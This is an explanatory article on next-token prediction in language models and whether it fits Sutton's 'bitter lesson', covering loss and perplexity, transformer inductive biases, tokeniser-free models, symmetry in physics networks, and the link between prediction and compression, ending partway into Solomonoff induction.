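# Next-token prediction on text as a general learning method that scales with compute

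## Next-token prediction and the bitter lesson

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the ways a piece of text could continue. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and almost zero to "wasn't". In next-token prediction, developers train such a model by running it over enormous amounts of existing text and adjusting it step by step to put more probability on the text that actually comes next. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini start from this kind of training.

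The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that, over the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that improve with more computation have ended up beating methods that build in researchers' own understanding of a problem. He called this the "bitter lesson". Many people in the field see next-token prediction on text as its clearest current example, though that view is open to dispute on several points.

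### What the model predicts

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In English, tokens mostly match words, but the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy comes to 27 tokens in Jurafsky and Martin's count. To write text, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text so far and runs the model again. A model that handles a sequence one element at a time, with each element conditioned on the earlier ones, is called autoregressive.

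Text prediction was studied long before computers could make it useful. Around 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a hidden text letter by letter, correcting their mistakes as they went. In one of his examples, the player guesses "THE" without help, has to be given the first three letters of "ROOM", and then guesses the M. Shannon wanted to measure how much information English carries, partly to help compress it (good prediction and good compression are closely related). Training a language model works in much the same way, except that each correction also adjusts the model's parameters.

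### Probability, loss and perplexity

A model that only ever predicts the next token still defines a probability for a whole text. The chain rule of probability gives it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the bar means "given". The equation is exact, and *Large Language Models* (2023) uses this factorisation to define the autoregressive class. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves, for an older network design that reads text step by step, that minimising next-token loss also makes longer stretches of output hard for any computationally limited test to distinguish from real text.

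Take the sentence "Rain fell all night", treat each word as a token, and suppose that a model gives these (made-up) probabilities:

| Token | Text before it | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | none | 1/32 | 3.47 |
| fell | Rain | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| all | Rain fell | 1/16 | 2.77 |
| night | Rain fell all | 1/2 | 0.69 |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1/4096 for the sentence. Longer texts get smaller and smaller products, so researchers work with an average per token. The cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, is the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

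$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

For this sentence it is 8.32 divided by 4, or 2.08. The name comes from a more general formula that compares a predicted distribution with a correct one. In ordinary pretraining, the "correct" distribution assigns probability 1 to the token that occurred, so the terms for all other tokens are zero.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here $e^{2.08}=8$. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a uniform choice among eight tokens. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The logarithm heavily penalizes giving a true token a very low probability. If the model had put 1/1000 on "night" instead of 1/2, with everything else unchanged, the loss would have been 3.63 and the perplexity about 38. Perplexities are hard to compare between models that split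 text into tokens differently, because the loss is averaged over tokens.

### How a model learns to predict

The oldest way to get such probabilities is to count. Jurafsky and Martin trained three counting models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 1.5 million words from the same newspaper. The model that used no context had a perplexity of 962. The one that used the preceding word had a perplexity of 170, and the one that used the preceding two words had a perplexity of 109.

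So context helps, but most longer word sequences never appear in the text being counted. Shakespeare's works contain about 885,000 words, with a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows about $7\times10^{17}$ four-word sequences, nearly all of which Shakespeare never wrote. After "It cannot be", a model that counts four-word sequences in Shakespeare has only six continuations to choose from, one of them a full stop.

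Modern models replace the table of counts with a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Training compares the network's probabilities with the actual text to compute the loss. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in that direction. The network learns by repeating this process over the whole corpus. During training, it always predicts from the true preceding tokens rather than its own predictions, which is called teacher forcing. The learning is self-supervised because the text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

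The usual network is the transformer, introduced in 2017 for machine translation. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on earlier positions, weighted by their content, and a small network then processes each position separately. The transformer finally produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities.

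Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, in which a model learns by next-token prediction on a large corpus. The resulting base model continues text and often ignores requests. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, one early GPT model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training covers the later stages that shape how the model behaves, of which Jurafsky and Martin list three. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same loss but applying it only to the responses. Preference alignment makes the model more likely to produce responses that people or other models chose, and less likely to produce those they rejected. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding the model for correct answers on tasks where a program can check them, such as mathematics.

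### Sutton's essay

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a wide margin. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award.

Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Over a typical research project, the available computation looks fixed. If it were, about the only way to improve a system would be to build in more of what its makers know about the domain, such as chess or speech. But over a somewhat longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead. Sutton grants that using knowledge and using computation need not conflict. In practice they tend to, because working on one leaves less time for the other, researchers become attached to their approach,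 and knowledge-heavy designs grow complicated in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

Four cases support the argument. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later, when the winning programs combined search with learning by self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate how good a position is.

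The same thing happened earlier in speech recognition. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military research agency, statistical methods that did far more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more data. Computer vision researchers once looked for edges or "generalized cylinders", but later replaced these methods with neural networks that build in only convolution (applying one small filter across the whole image) and a few invariances.

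Chess is a less clear-cut example than this suggests. In notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the 1997 program, examined some 200 million positions a second at its peak, but evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature, which mattered in the match against Kasparov, concerned the value of a rook behind a pawn that might capture an enemy pawn. Nielsen calls the system a hybrid. AlphaZero, two decades later, is a clearer example because it started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

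The lesson therefore depends heavily on the word "ultimately". It gives no time scale, so it can be true without being much help in predicting which method will work best over the next five or ten years. Nielsen also mentions integer factorisation, where better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than faster chips, and operating systems, which nobody builds with deep learning. Sutton's cases are good ones, but he selected them, so the essay is better evidence for a strong tendency than for a law.

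Sutton names two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit: search, which uses computation to examine possibilities, and learning, which uses it to improve from data or experience. Pretraining a language model is a form of learning. Sutton advises researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because the world's complexity is endless, and to build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity.

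### Three tests for a method

The wording of Sutton's essay implies three tests that a method should pass if it fits the lesson, though the essay doesn't list them as tests or discuss language models.

- *It does not rely on researchers' knowledge of the domain.* The target is knowledge that designers put into the system, such as phonemes or pawn structure. The test has to be a matter of degree, since Sutton counts modern vision networks as a success for the lesson even though their designers built in convolution.
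- *It is general across domains.* A better formula for valuing rooks is useless outside chess. Search worked for both chess and Go, and learning has a part in all four of Sutton's histories.
- *It keeps gaining as compute grows*, even when the amount of compute is already very great. Early success counts for little here. Sutton's complaint about built-in knowledge is that it always helps in the short term, then plateaus, and may even hold back further progress.

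### The case for pretraining, in six premises

In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people have used the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton said that whether these models fit the lesson is "an interesting question". The argument that they do has six premises.

1. Little is built in. The loss makes no mention of grammar, arithmetic or history, and the program that minimises it can be very short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt*, presented a single file of 200 lines that trains and runs a small GPT without any outside software libraries. "Everything else is just efficiency," Karpathy writes of what the file leaves out.

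2. Prediction is a general objective. Almost any task that people can put into words becomes a question about which token comes next. To find out whether "I like Jackie Chan" expresses a positive or negative feeling, Jurafsky and Martin suggest, give the model "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and see whether "positive" or "negative" gets the higher probability. Translation and question answering work in the same way.

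3. Loss falls with compute, and lower loss brings ability. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the loss as depending in an "almost law-like manner" on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute. Researchers call the fitted formulas scaling laws. One such result, from 2022, is that the best model size and the best amount of data each grow roughly as the square root of compute, so that a hundred times the compute calls for a model about ten times larger and about ten times as much text. That lower loss also brings ability is a separate claim. It says that a model which predicts better can also do more.

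4. Predicting text requires modelling the world and its authors. The word after "The square root of 4 is" depends on arithmetic, and the next line of a letter depends on what its writer knows and wants. On this premise, a model can push its loss low enough only by representing the things that produced the text. This is meant to explain why better prediction should bring more than fluent prose.

5. The recipe works on other sequences. Nothing in the chain-rule formula refers to language, and $x_t$ could as well be a note in a melody or a letter of DNA. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) already describes the training data as sequences that represent text or patches of an image.

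6. Neither generation errors nor finite text caps it. In training, the model conditions on what people really wrote. When it generates, it conditions on its own output, so a mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it, and in a long answer mistakes might pile up. The supply of text is a different worry, because people have written only so much and the largest models already train on tens of trillions of tokens. The premise is that neither problem sets a ceiling on what the method can reach.

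## How much is built into a transformer language model

Karpathy's 200-line program is some evidence that little is built into a transformer language model, but short code can still contain a strong assumption. For example, one line can restrict a model to using only the previous word, which severely limits what it can learn. Researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner favour some explanations of its data over others before it has seen any.

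### What the design assumes

A standard transformer language model has four main ones.

- *Attention over earlier positions.* Each prediction can draw directly on any earlier token in the context, however far back, and never on a later one.
- *Position encoding.* Within a layer, attention takes no account of the order of the earlier tokens, so designers add a signal for where each token stands, or for how far apart two tokens are.
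- *Weight sharing.* The same parameters process every position, so whatever the network learns about a word at the start of a passage also applies at the end.
- *A fixed tokeniser.* A separate program splits the text into tokens, and training can't revise its choices. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, describe the usual method, byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes or characters (a plain English letter takes one byte) and keeps merging the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, 128,000 in the Llama 3 tokeniser they use.

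A transformer's design includes no grammar, word classes, store of facts or rules of logic, so a trained model that makes verbs agree with their subjects learned to do so from its training text. In a hand-written grammar, linguists supply the rules, and the program handles only the cases they foresaw. Older models based on counting, called n-gram models, contain no more linguistic knowledge than a transformer, but their assumptions limit them far more. They ignore all but the last few words and treat "cat" and "kitten" as unrelated entries in a table, so evidence about one never helps with the other.

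Recurrent networks, the leading design before 2017, are closer to the transformer. The best known, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), has no built-in grammar either. But recurrent networks read tokens in order and update a fixed-size memory at each step, so a word 500 tokens back can affect the next prediction only if some trace of it survives 500 updates. A transformer's attention reaches that word in one step.

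### No learner is free of bias

A learner with no biases could not generalise, and the no-free-lunch theorems make this precise. Suppose a learner has seen yes-or-no labels for some cases and has to guess the label of a new one. If every possible labelling of all the cases is equally likely, the labels seen so far carry no information about the new case, because each labelling that gives it "yes" is matched by one that gives it "no" and is otherwise identical. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all such problems, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right. A later theorem, which assumes nothing about how likely each problem is, shows that for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly and another learner does perfectly.

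Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems look nothing like a uniform draw from all possible ones. This challenges the common conclusion that each field needs its own specially designed learner. They measure the difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Almost all possible data is incompressible by this measure, since at most one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself, but real datasets compress heavily. If neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns, one kind of network could do well on many unrelated problems without contradicting the no free lunch theorems.

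In one of several tests for that preference, they converted tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into small images, one per row, with one pixel per column. They then trained a convolutional network, a design made for photographs, to predict the labels. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the network's assumptions about images did not help. It still generalised well, about as well as its compressibility alone would guarantee.

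Researchers generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, roughly as in an idealised scheme called Solomonoff induction. The 175-billion-parameter version favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text, but GPT-2 networks with random parameters, before any training, also produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones.

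This is good evidence that the lean towards simplicity exists, but weaker evidence that it explains success with language. In the test on untrained networks, the "simple" sequences were ten symbols long and made by repeating a shorter pattern. A tendency to produce repetitive sequences doesn't show that a network will learn English syntax easily. Goldblum and colleagues also describe a bias that works against transformers. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input, which rules out many simple algorithms that would generalise well. On problems with recursive structure, it tends to learn shortcuts that fail on new cases.

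So "few priors" has to mean a broad, weak prior. That's enough for Sutton's argument, which is against building in knowledge of a particular domain. The design choices also contain little information, since picking one design out of 100 million conveys fewer than 27 bits. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tested all 100 million on 20,000 held-out examples and picked the best, its measured score would differ from its true score by less than 3.4 percentage points with over 99% probability. The calculation doesn't include the work of coming up with the candidates, which took researchers decades.

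### Architecture or scale

Although the transformer's design contains little, early evidence suggested that design affects how much a model gains from scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, trained on the same text with the same tokeniser. The plain transformer gained most from added compute, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. The Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search, did well at small sizes but lost its lead at larger ones. Going from the "base" to the "large" size improved the plain transformer's pretraining score by 8.4%, but improved Performer's, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, by only 2.7%. ALBERT, which reuses one set of weights in every layer, got worse at answering questions as it grew, falling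 from 77.1 to 27.3 on one benchmark.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the compute that LSTMs and transformers need to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. The gap widens with scale, so they estimate that it was 77 times at the compute levels of 2017 and, by extrapolation, 352 times at those of 2023. They reconstruct a total efficiency gain over the LSTM of about 3,360 times by 2023. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which lets multiplied gains be added. When they removed four later refinements, including newer position encodings and activation functions, the transformer needed more compute but improved with scale at nearly the same rate.

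The 352 figure is much less reliable than the finding that the gap widens. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that discusses an earlier version of the study, objects that the LSTM runs stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute), about five orders of magnitude short of the scale in question. Gundlach and colleagues also caution that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but published very little on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

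Refinements since the switch to transformers seem to have saved less compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 at up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs. Better recipes cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 3.7, and better data, which people had to select and filter, cut it by a factor of 12. The oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the biggest architectural step. Patel and Han also argue that later model work was mainly valuable for keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

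Architecture and scale therefore worked together, because the transformer let models improve more with additional compute. This fits the bitter lesson fairly well, since an LSTM has no more knowledge of language built in than a transformer does, and switching to the transformer removed a bottleneck. It doesn't fit the looser version, that any general method will work with enough compute, because LSTMs and Performers are also general but scale worse.

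### Replacing the tokeniser

The tokeniser is the part of the standard recipe that least fits Sutton's bitter lesson. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, call it a "handcrafted preprocessing step" and cite Sutton's essay as a reason to remove it. The model could instead process individual bytes or characters, but this makes sequences about four times longer, and the network has to run at every step.

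Limisiewicz and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance at equal training compute. They report the loss in bits per byte of text (lower is better), so that models with different tokenisers can be compared.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Characters | Byte-pair encoding | Character model worse by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 1.268 | 1.064 | 19% |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.052 | 0.946 | 11% |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.925 | 0.866 | 7% |
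| $2\times10^{21}$ | 0.903 | 0.848 | 6% |

The built-in part still helps at the top of this range, but by less and less.

Other designs keep the grouping but use a network to set where each group begins. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) used a small byte-level model to estimate how uncertain each next byte is, and started a new group, or patch, wherever the uncertainty was high. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the M of "Mozart" is hard to predict, but the remaining letters are easy. The large network runs once per patch, so most of the computation goes to the hard predictions. At sizes up to 8 billion parameters, the design matched Llama 3 with equal training compute. Its segmenter is still a separate component trained beforehand, as a tokeniser is.

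H-Net, by Hwang and colleagues, goes further by learning chunk boundaries together with the rest of the network. It compares the internal representations of neighbouring bytes and starts a new chunk where they differ enough. With compute and data matched, H-Net beat a transformer that used byte-pair encoding, and a version with two levels of chunking performed as well on downstream tasks as a tokenised transformer twice its size. Its gains were largest on material that tokenisers handle poorly, such as Chinese, computer code and DNA. The designers still made some more abstract choices, deciding that dissimilar neighbours mark a boundary and setting a target for how far the network should compress the text. The learned chunks were 4.5 to 5 bytes long, close to the length of byte-pair encoding tokens.

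A plain transformer can apparently learn to group bytes without a component built for the task. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained one on bytes, with a modified training schedule and extra input features for short runs of bytes. When it copied a string of words with the spaces removed, attention in its middle layers concentrated near the ends of words. Seven of its 28 layers could run on groups of about four bytes with little loss of performance and no retraining. At one billion parameters, it scored 99.6% on a test of manipulating words and letters, compared with 76.4% for a model with ordinary tokens. The byte model was better at overall prediction when the models had the same number of parameters, but worse when they used the same amount of compute.

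Cutting text into patches of a fixed length is cruder than byte-pair encoding and works less well. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compares the two in models of 350 million parameters, and the fixed patches came out 4.9 to 9.3% worse in bits per byte across text, code and mathematics. Developers can also convert a finished model from tokens to bytes. *Bolmo* (2025) describes models of 1 and 7 billion parameters that were converted this way and matched or beat leading tokenised models. Since they built on what the original models had learned from tokens, they don't show that training on bytes from the start would work as well.

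It is unclear how long tokenisers will remain useful as compute grows. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the best group size shrinks with more compute, from 3.69 bytes at $10^{20}$ FLOPs to 3.33 at $2\times10^{21}$ for models that learn their groups. If their fitted formula for these models is extrapolated, the best size reaches a single byte only at around $10^{36}$ FLOPs, far beyond any training run. Their formula for ordinary tokenisers puts that point at around $10^{25}$ FLOPs, which is less than Llama 3.1 405B used. The direction of the trend fits Sutton's argument, but neither extrapolation is reliable.

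### Where built-in knowledge still helps

Physics is a harder test, because some of the assumptions that designers build into networks there are exactly true. For example, chemists use neural networks to predict the forces on the atoms in a molecule, and when the molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it. Designers can build this symmetry, called equivariance, into the network or let the network learn it, for instance from rotated copies of the training examples.

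Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared the two approaches on a simpler problem, the interactions of rigid bodies. Ordinary networks trained on rotated copies needed no more data than symmetric networks, given enough passes over the data, but the symmetric networks performed better at every compute budget. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four network designs on 34 million molecular examples. Error fell faster with compute in designs with more symmetry, so their advantage grew with scale. Penalising an ordinary network for breaking the symmetry did not bring the same benefit. They present this as evidence against the bitter lesson's advice on symmetries, and it is the most direct challenge to that advice among these studies.

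Other results, however, suggest that less needs to be built in. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, gave a plain transformer only atom types, coordinates and overall properties such as charge. In its early layers, attention between two atoms fell roughly with the inverse square of the distance, as electrostatic force does, and dropped away at 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers usually set a cutoff by hand. With a billion parameters, the transformer was competitive with a physics-based network trained with the same data and compute. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, found that on large datasets, networks without built-in rotation symmetry can be faster and more accurate than networks with it, though they often need more passes over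 the data.

Part of the disagreement may come from the studies' use of different unconstrained models for comparison. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found plain transformers unstable on this task and used a simpler network, while Bigi and colleagues ran a transformer over each atom's surroundings. Learned symmetry also remains inexact. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) reports scores above 0.98, mostly 1.000, on a strict rotation test for models with the symmetry built in, and scores near zero for models that learn it. Training on more rotated examples is an easy remedy, and Bigi and colleagues found that small violations seldom matter in practice.

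Bigi and colleagues also estimate which symmetries a network can learn. Covering the rotations around an atom finely enough takes about 20,000 copies of an example, which is feasible with a large dataset. Teaching a network to ignore the order in which it receives 30 neighbouring atoms would take 30! copies, or about $3\times10^{32}$, so even their "unconstrained" networks have that symmetry built in. Weight sharing similarly saves a language model from having to learn every word afresh at every position in the context. There is less reason to build in grammar, because its rules vary between languages and have exceptions, and ordinary text is full of examples to learn them from.

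## Prediction as compression

A broad, weak prior lets one kind of network learn from many kinds of data, but it doesn't explain why learning to predict text should teach a network anything useful beyond that task. One of the oldest explanations comes from information theory, where it is a theorem that a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Since at least the 1990s, some researchers have argued that compressing data well takes much of what people call intelligence, but that claim is much less certain.

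### Turning probabilities into bits

A lossless compressor turns a message into a string of bits from which a decoder can recover the message exactly. It saves space by giving likely messages short codes and unlikely messages long ones. Shannon proved in 1948 how far this can go. If messages $x$ occur with probabilities $p(x)$, no code can have an average length below the entropy:

$$H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

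The ideal length for a single message is $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so a message with a probability of 1/8 should take 3 bits.

Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, comes within two bits of the ideal for a whole message, however long it is. The sender and the receiver need the same predictive model. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first symbol, and keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that actually occurs. The sender then divides that part using the probabilities for the second symbol, and so on. Suppose that the alphabet is A, B and C, and the message is BAC:

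| Symbol | Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.1 |

The final width, 0.1, is the product of the three probabilities, so it equals the probability the model gave the whole message. The sender needs the shortest string of bits that picks out a range inside this interval. Binary fractions that start 0.1010 run from 0.625 to 0.6875, which fits, and no shorter string does, so the code is 1010. The receiver turns 1010 back into 0.625 and repeats the divisions. Since 0.625 lies between 0.5 and 0.75, the first symbol is B. It then lies in A's part of that interval, and in C's part of A's, so the next two symbols are A and C. The receiver also needs an end marker or an agreed length to know where to stop. The code takes 4 bits, compared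 with an ideal length of 3.32 bits and the 6 bits needed when using two bits for every symbol.

The connection with the training loss follows from the chain rule. If $q$ is the model's distribution, then

$$-\log_2 q(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log_2 q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The left side is the ideal length of the compressed text. The right side is the loss added up over all the tokens, in bits instead of natural-log units. The model that gave "Rain fell all night" a probability of 1/4096 could therefore compress it to 12 bits, plus at most 2, while the plain text takes 152 bits at eight bits per character. Averaged over text from the true distribution $p$, the length is

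$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log_2 q(x)]=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of bits wasted because $q$ differs from $p$. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so the divergence is the only part that training can reduce.

### Turning a compressor into a predictor

Less obviously, a compressor can also be used as a predictor. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) did this with gzip, a common file compressor. To get probabilities for the next symbol, they added each possible symbol to the data so far, measured how many bits this added to the compressed length, and halved the probability for every extra bit. They had both gzip and Chinchilla 70B, a language model from 2022, continue photographs from the left half of each row, and gzip produced much noisier images.

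Weak compression is not the only reason gzip makes a poor predictor. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that next-token predictors are equivalent to order-preserving compressors, which give alphabetically earlier messages alphabetically earlier codes. Arithmetic coding has this property. A predictor whose expected loss is within $\delta$ bits of the entropy gives an order-preserving compressor within $\delta+2$ bits of it. In the other direction, an order-preserving compressor within $\delta$ bits of the entropy gives a predictor within $\delta$ bits of it.

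Feeding random bits into a compressor's decoder turns it into a predictor. A message whose code is $\ell$ bits long comes out with a probability of at least $2^{-\ell}$, the chance that the random bits begin with its code. Finding the probability of the next token then requires adding up the probabilities of all the messages that begin with a given prefix. Other codes can scatter the random strings that produce these messages, but an order-preserving code keeps them in one unbroken range, and a binary search quickly finds its two ends.

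Mazor and colleagues also show that the order condition is necessary if and only if a slightly weakened form of one-way functions exists. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern cryptography depends on them. For example, a string might consist of a long pseudorandom sequence followed by the short seed that generated it. A compressor can keep only the seed, but a predictor that reads from left to right has to guess the sequence before it reaches the seed, so its excess loss grows in proportion to the length. Even a perfect compressor may therefore not yield a usable language model, although every language model is a compressor.

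### Counting the model's own size

A receiver can't decode anything without the model, and a fair comparison has to include it. Otherwise, a program could contain the whole text and "compress" it to nothing. A two-part code adds the length of the model's description to the length of the data encoded with it:

$$L_{\text{two-part}}=L(\theta)-\log_2 p_\theta(x)$$

In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed one megabyte of 2026 news articles with Qwen3 models, which were released the year before. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, needed only 0.80 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for gzip and 8 for uncompressed text. Including the model's weights, at one byte each, raised its figure to 4,801. The weights have a fixed size, though, so they add fewer bits per byte as the data grows. Greene estimates that on about 2.88 gigabytes of similar news, the model would beat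 zstd, a newer conventional compressor, even with its weights included.

Prequential coding avoids sending the weights at all. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data with that network, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on it in exactly the same way, which keeps their weights identical. The sender encodes the next batch with the updated network, and so on. If $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the weights before training on $x_t$, and $c$ is the length of the training program, the total is

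$$L_{\text{preq}}=c+\sum_{t}-\log_2 p_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The sum of the losses during training is the area under the loss curve. Extra parameters don't increase this sum unless they make the network learn more slowly.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares ways of encoding the labels of MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Listing the labels takes 199,000 bits. Sending a network's weights as 32-bit numbers takes more than 8.6 million bits, while a prequential code took 4,100. Networks can also memorise randomly assigned labels and get every training example right, but no code can shorten those labels. Compression therefore distinguishes learning from memorising, which training accuracy does not.

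A pretraining run that passes once through its corpus is in effect a prequential code for that corpus. Even a two-part code would compress well at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take up about 0.8 terabytes at two bytes each, compared with about 60 terabytes of training text at roughly four bytes per token.

The Large Text Compression Benchmark is a public contest to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia, and the score includes the size of the decoder and everything it needs. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) describes an entry that combines both kinds of code. The entry stores 4.33 megabytes of trained weights as a starting point for a transformer with 163 million parameters, which keeps learning as it compresses the file. The decoder repeats the same learning. The total was 105,388,353 bytes, or about 0.84 bits per byte of the original. Storing all 163 million parameters at two bytes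 each would have taken about three times as much space. When He submitted the entry in September 2026, it ranked second overall and first among those that used only a neural network for prediction.

### A text model on images and sound

Compression can also test whether a model trained on text has learned anything more general. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B with arithmetic coding to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. They compared it with PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and audio. The figures are compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the model's weights. For the conventional compressors, they come from the better of two ways of dividing up the data.

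| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 68.6 | 36.4 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer trained only on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

(The paper's abstract has lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which don't match its table of results.)

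Chinchilla's training data was web text, books and code. Its weights did not change during the test, so it had to learn the statistics of each patch or clip from the earlier bytes in the same 2,048-byte sequence. The small transformer couldn't do this and made the images and speech more than twice as large. Chinchilla's result is useless as practical compression because its weights take up 140 gigabytes, and including them brings the total to about 14,000% of the original size.

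The audio result has also held up poorly on other recordings. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) reports that FLAC beat this approach in nearly all cases. The language models compressed better than FLAC on only two datasets, both 8-bit. On 8-bit recordings of birds, for example, FLAC shrank the files about sixfold, while the language models shrank them about fourfold. It seems that a text model can learn some patterns in sound from a short context, but it doesn't reliably match methods designed for sound.

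### The ideal predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a perfect general predictor, now called Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more. It predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote of these programs, then drops the ones that were wrong.

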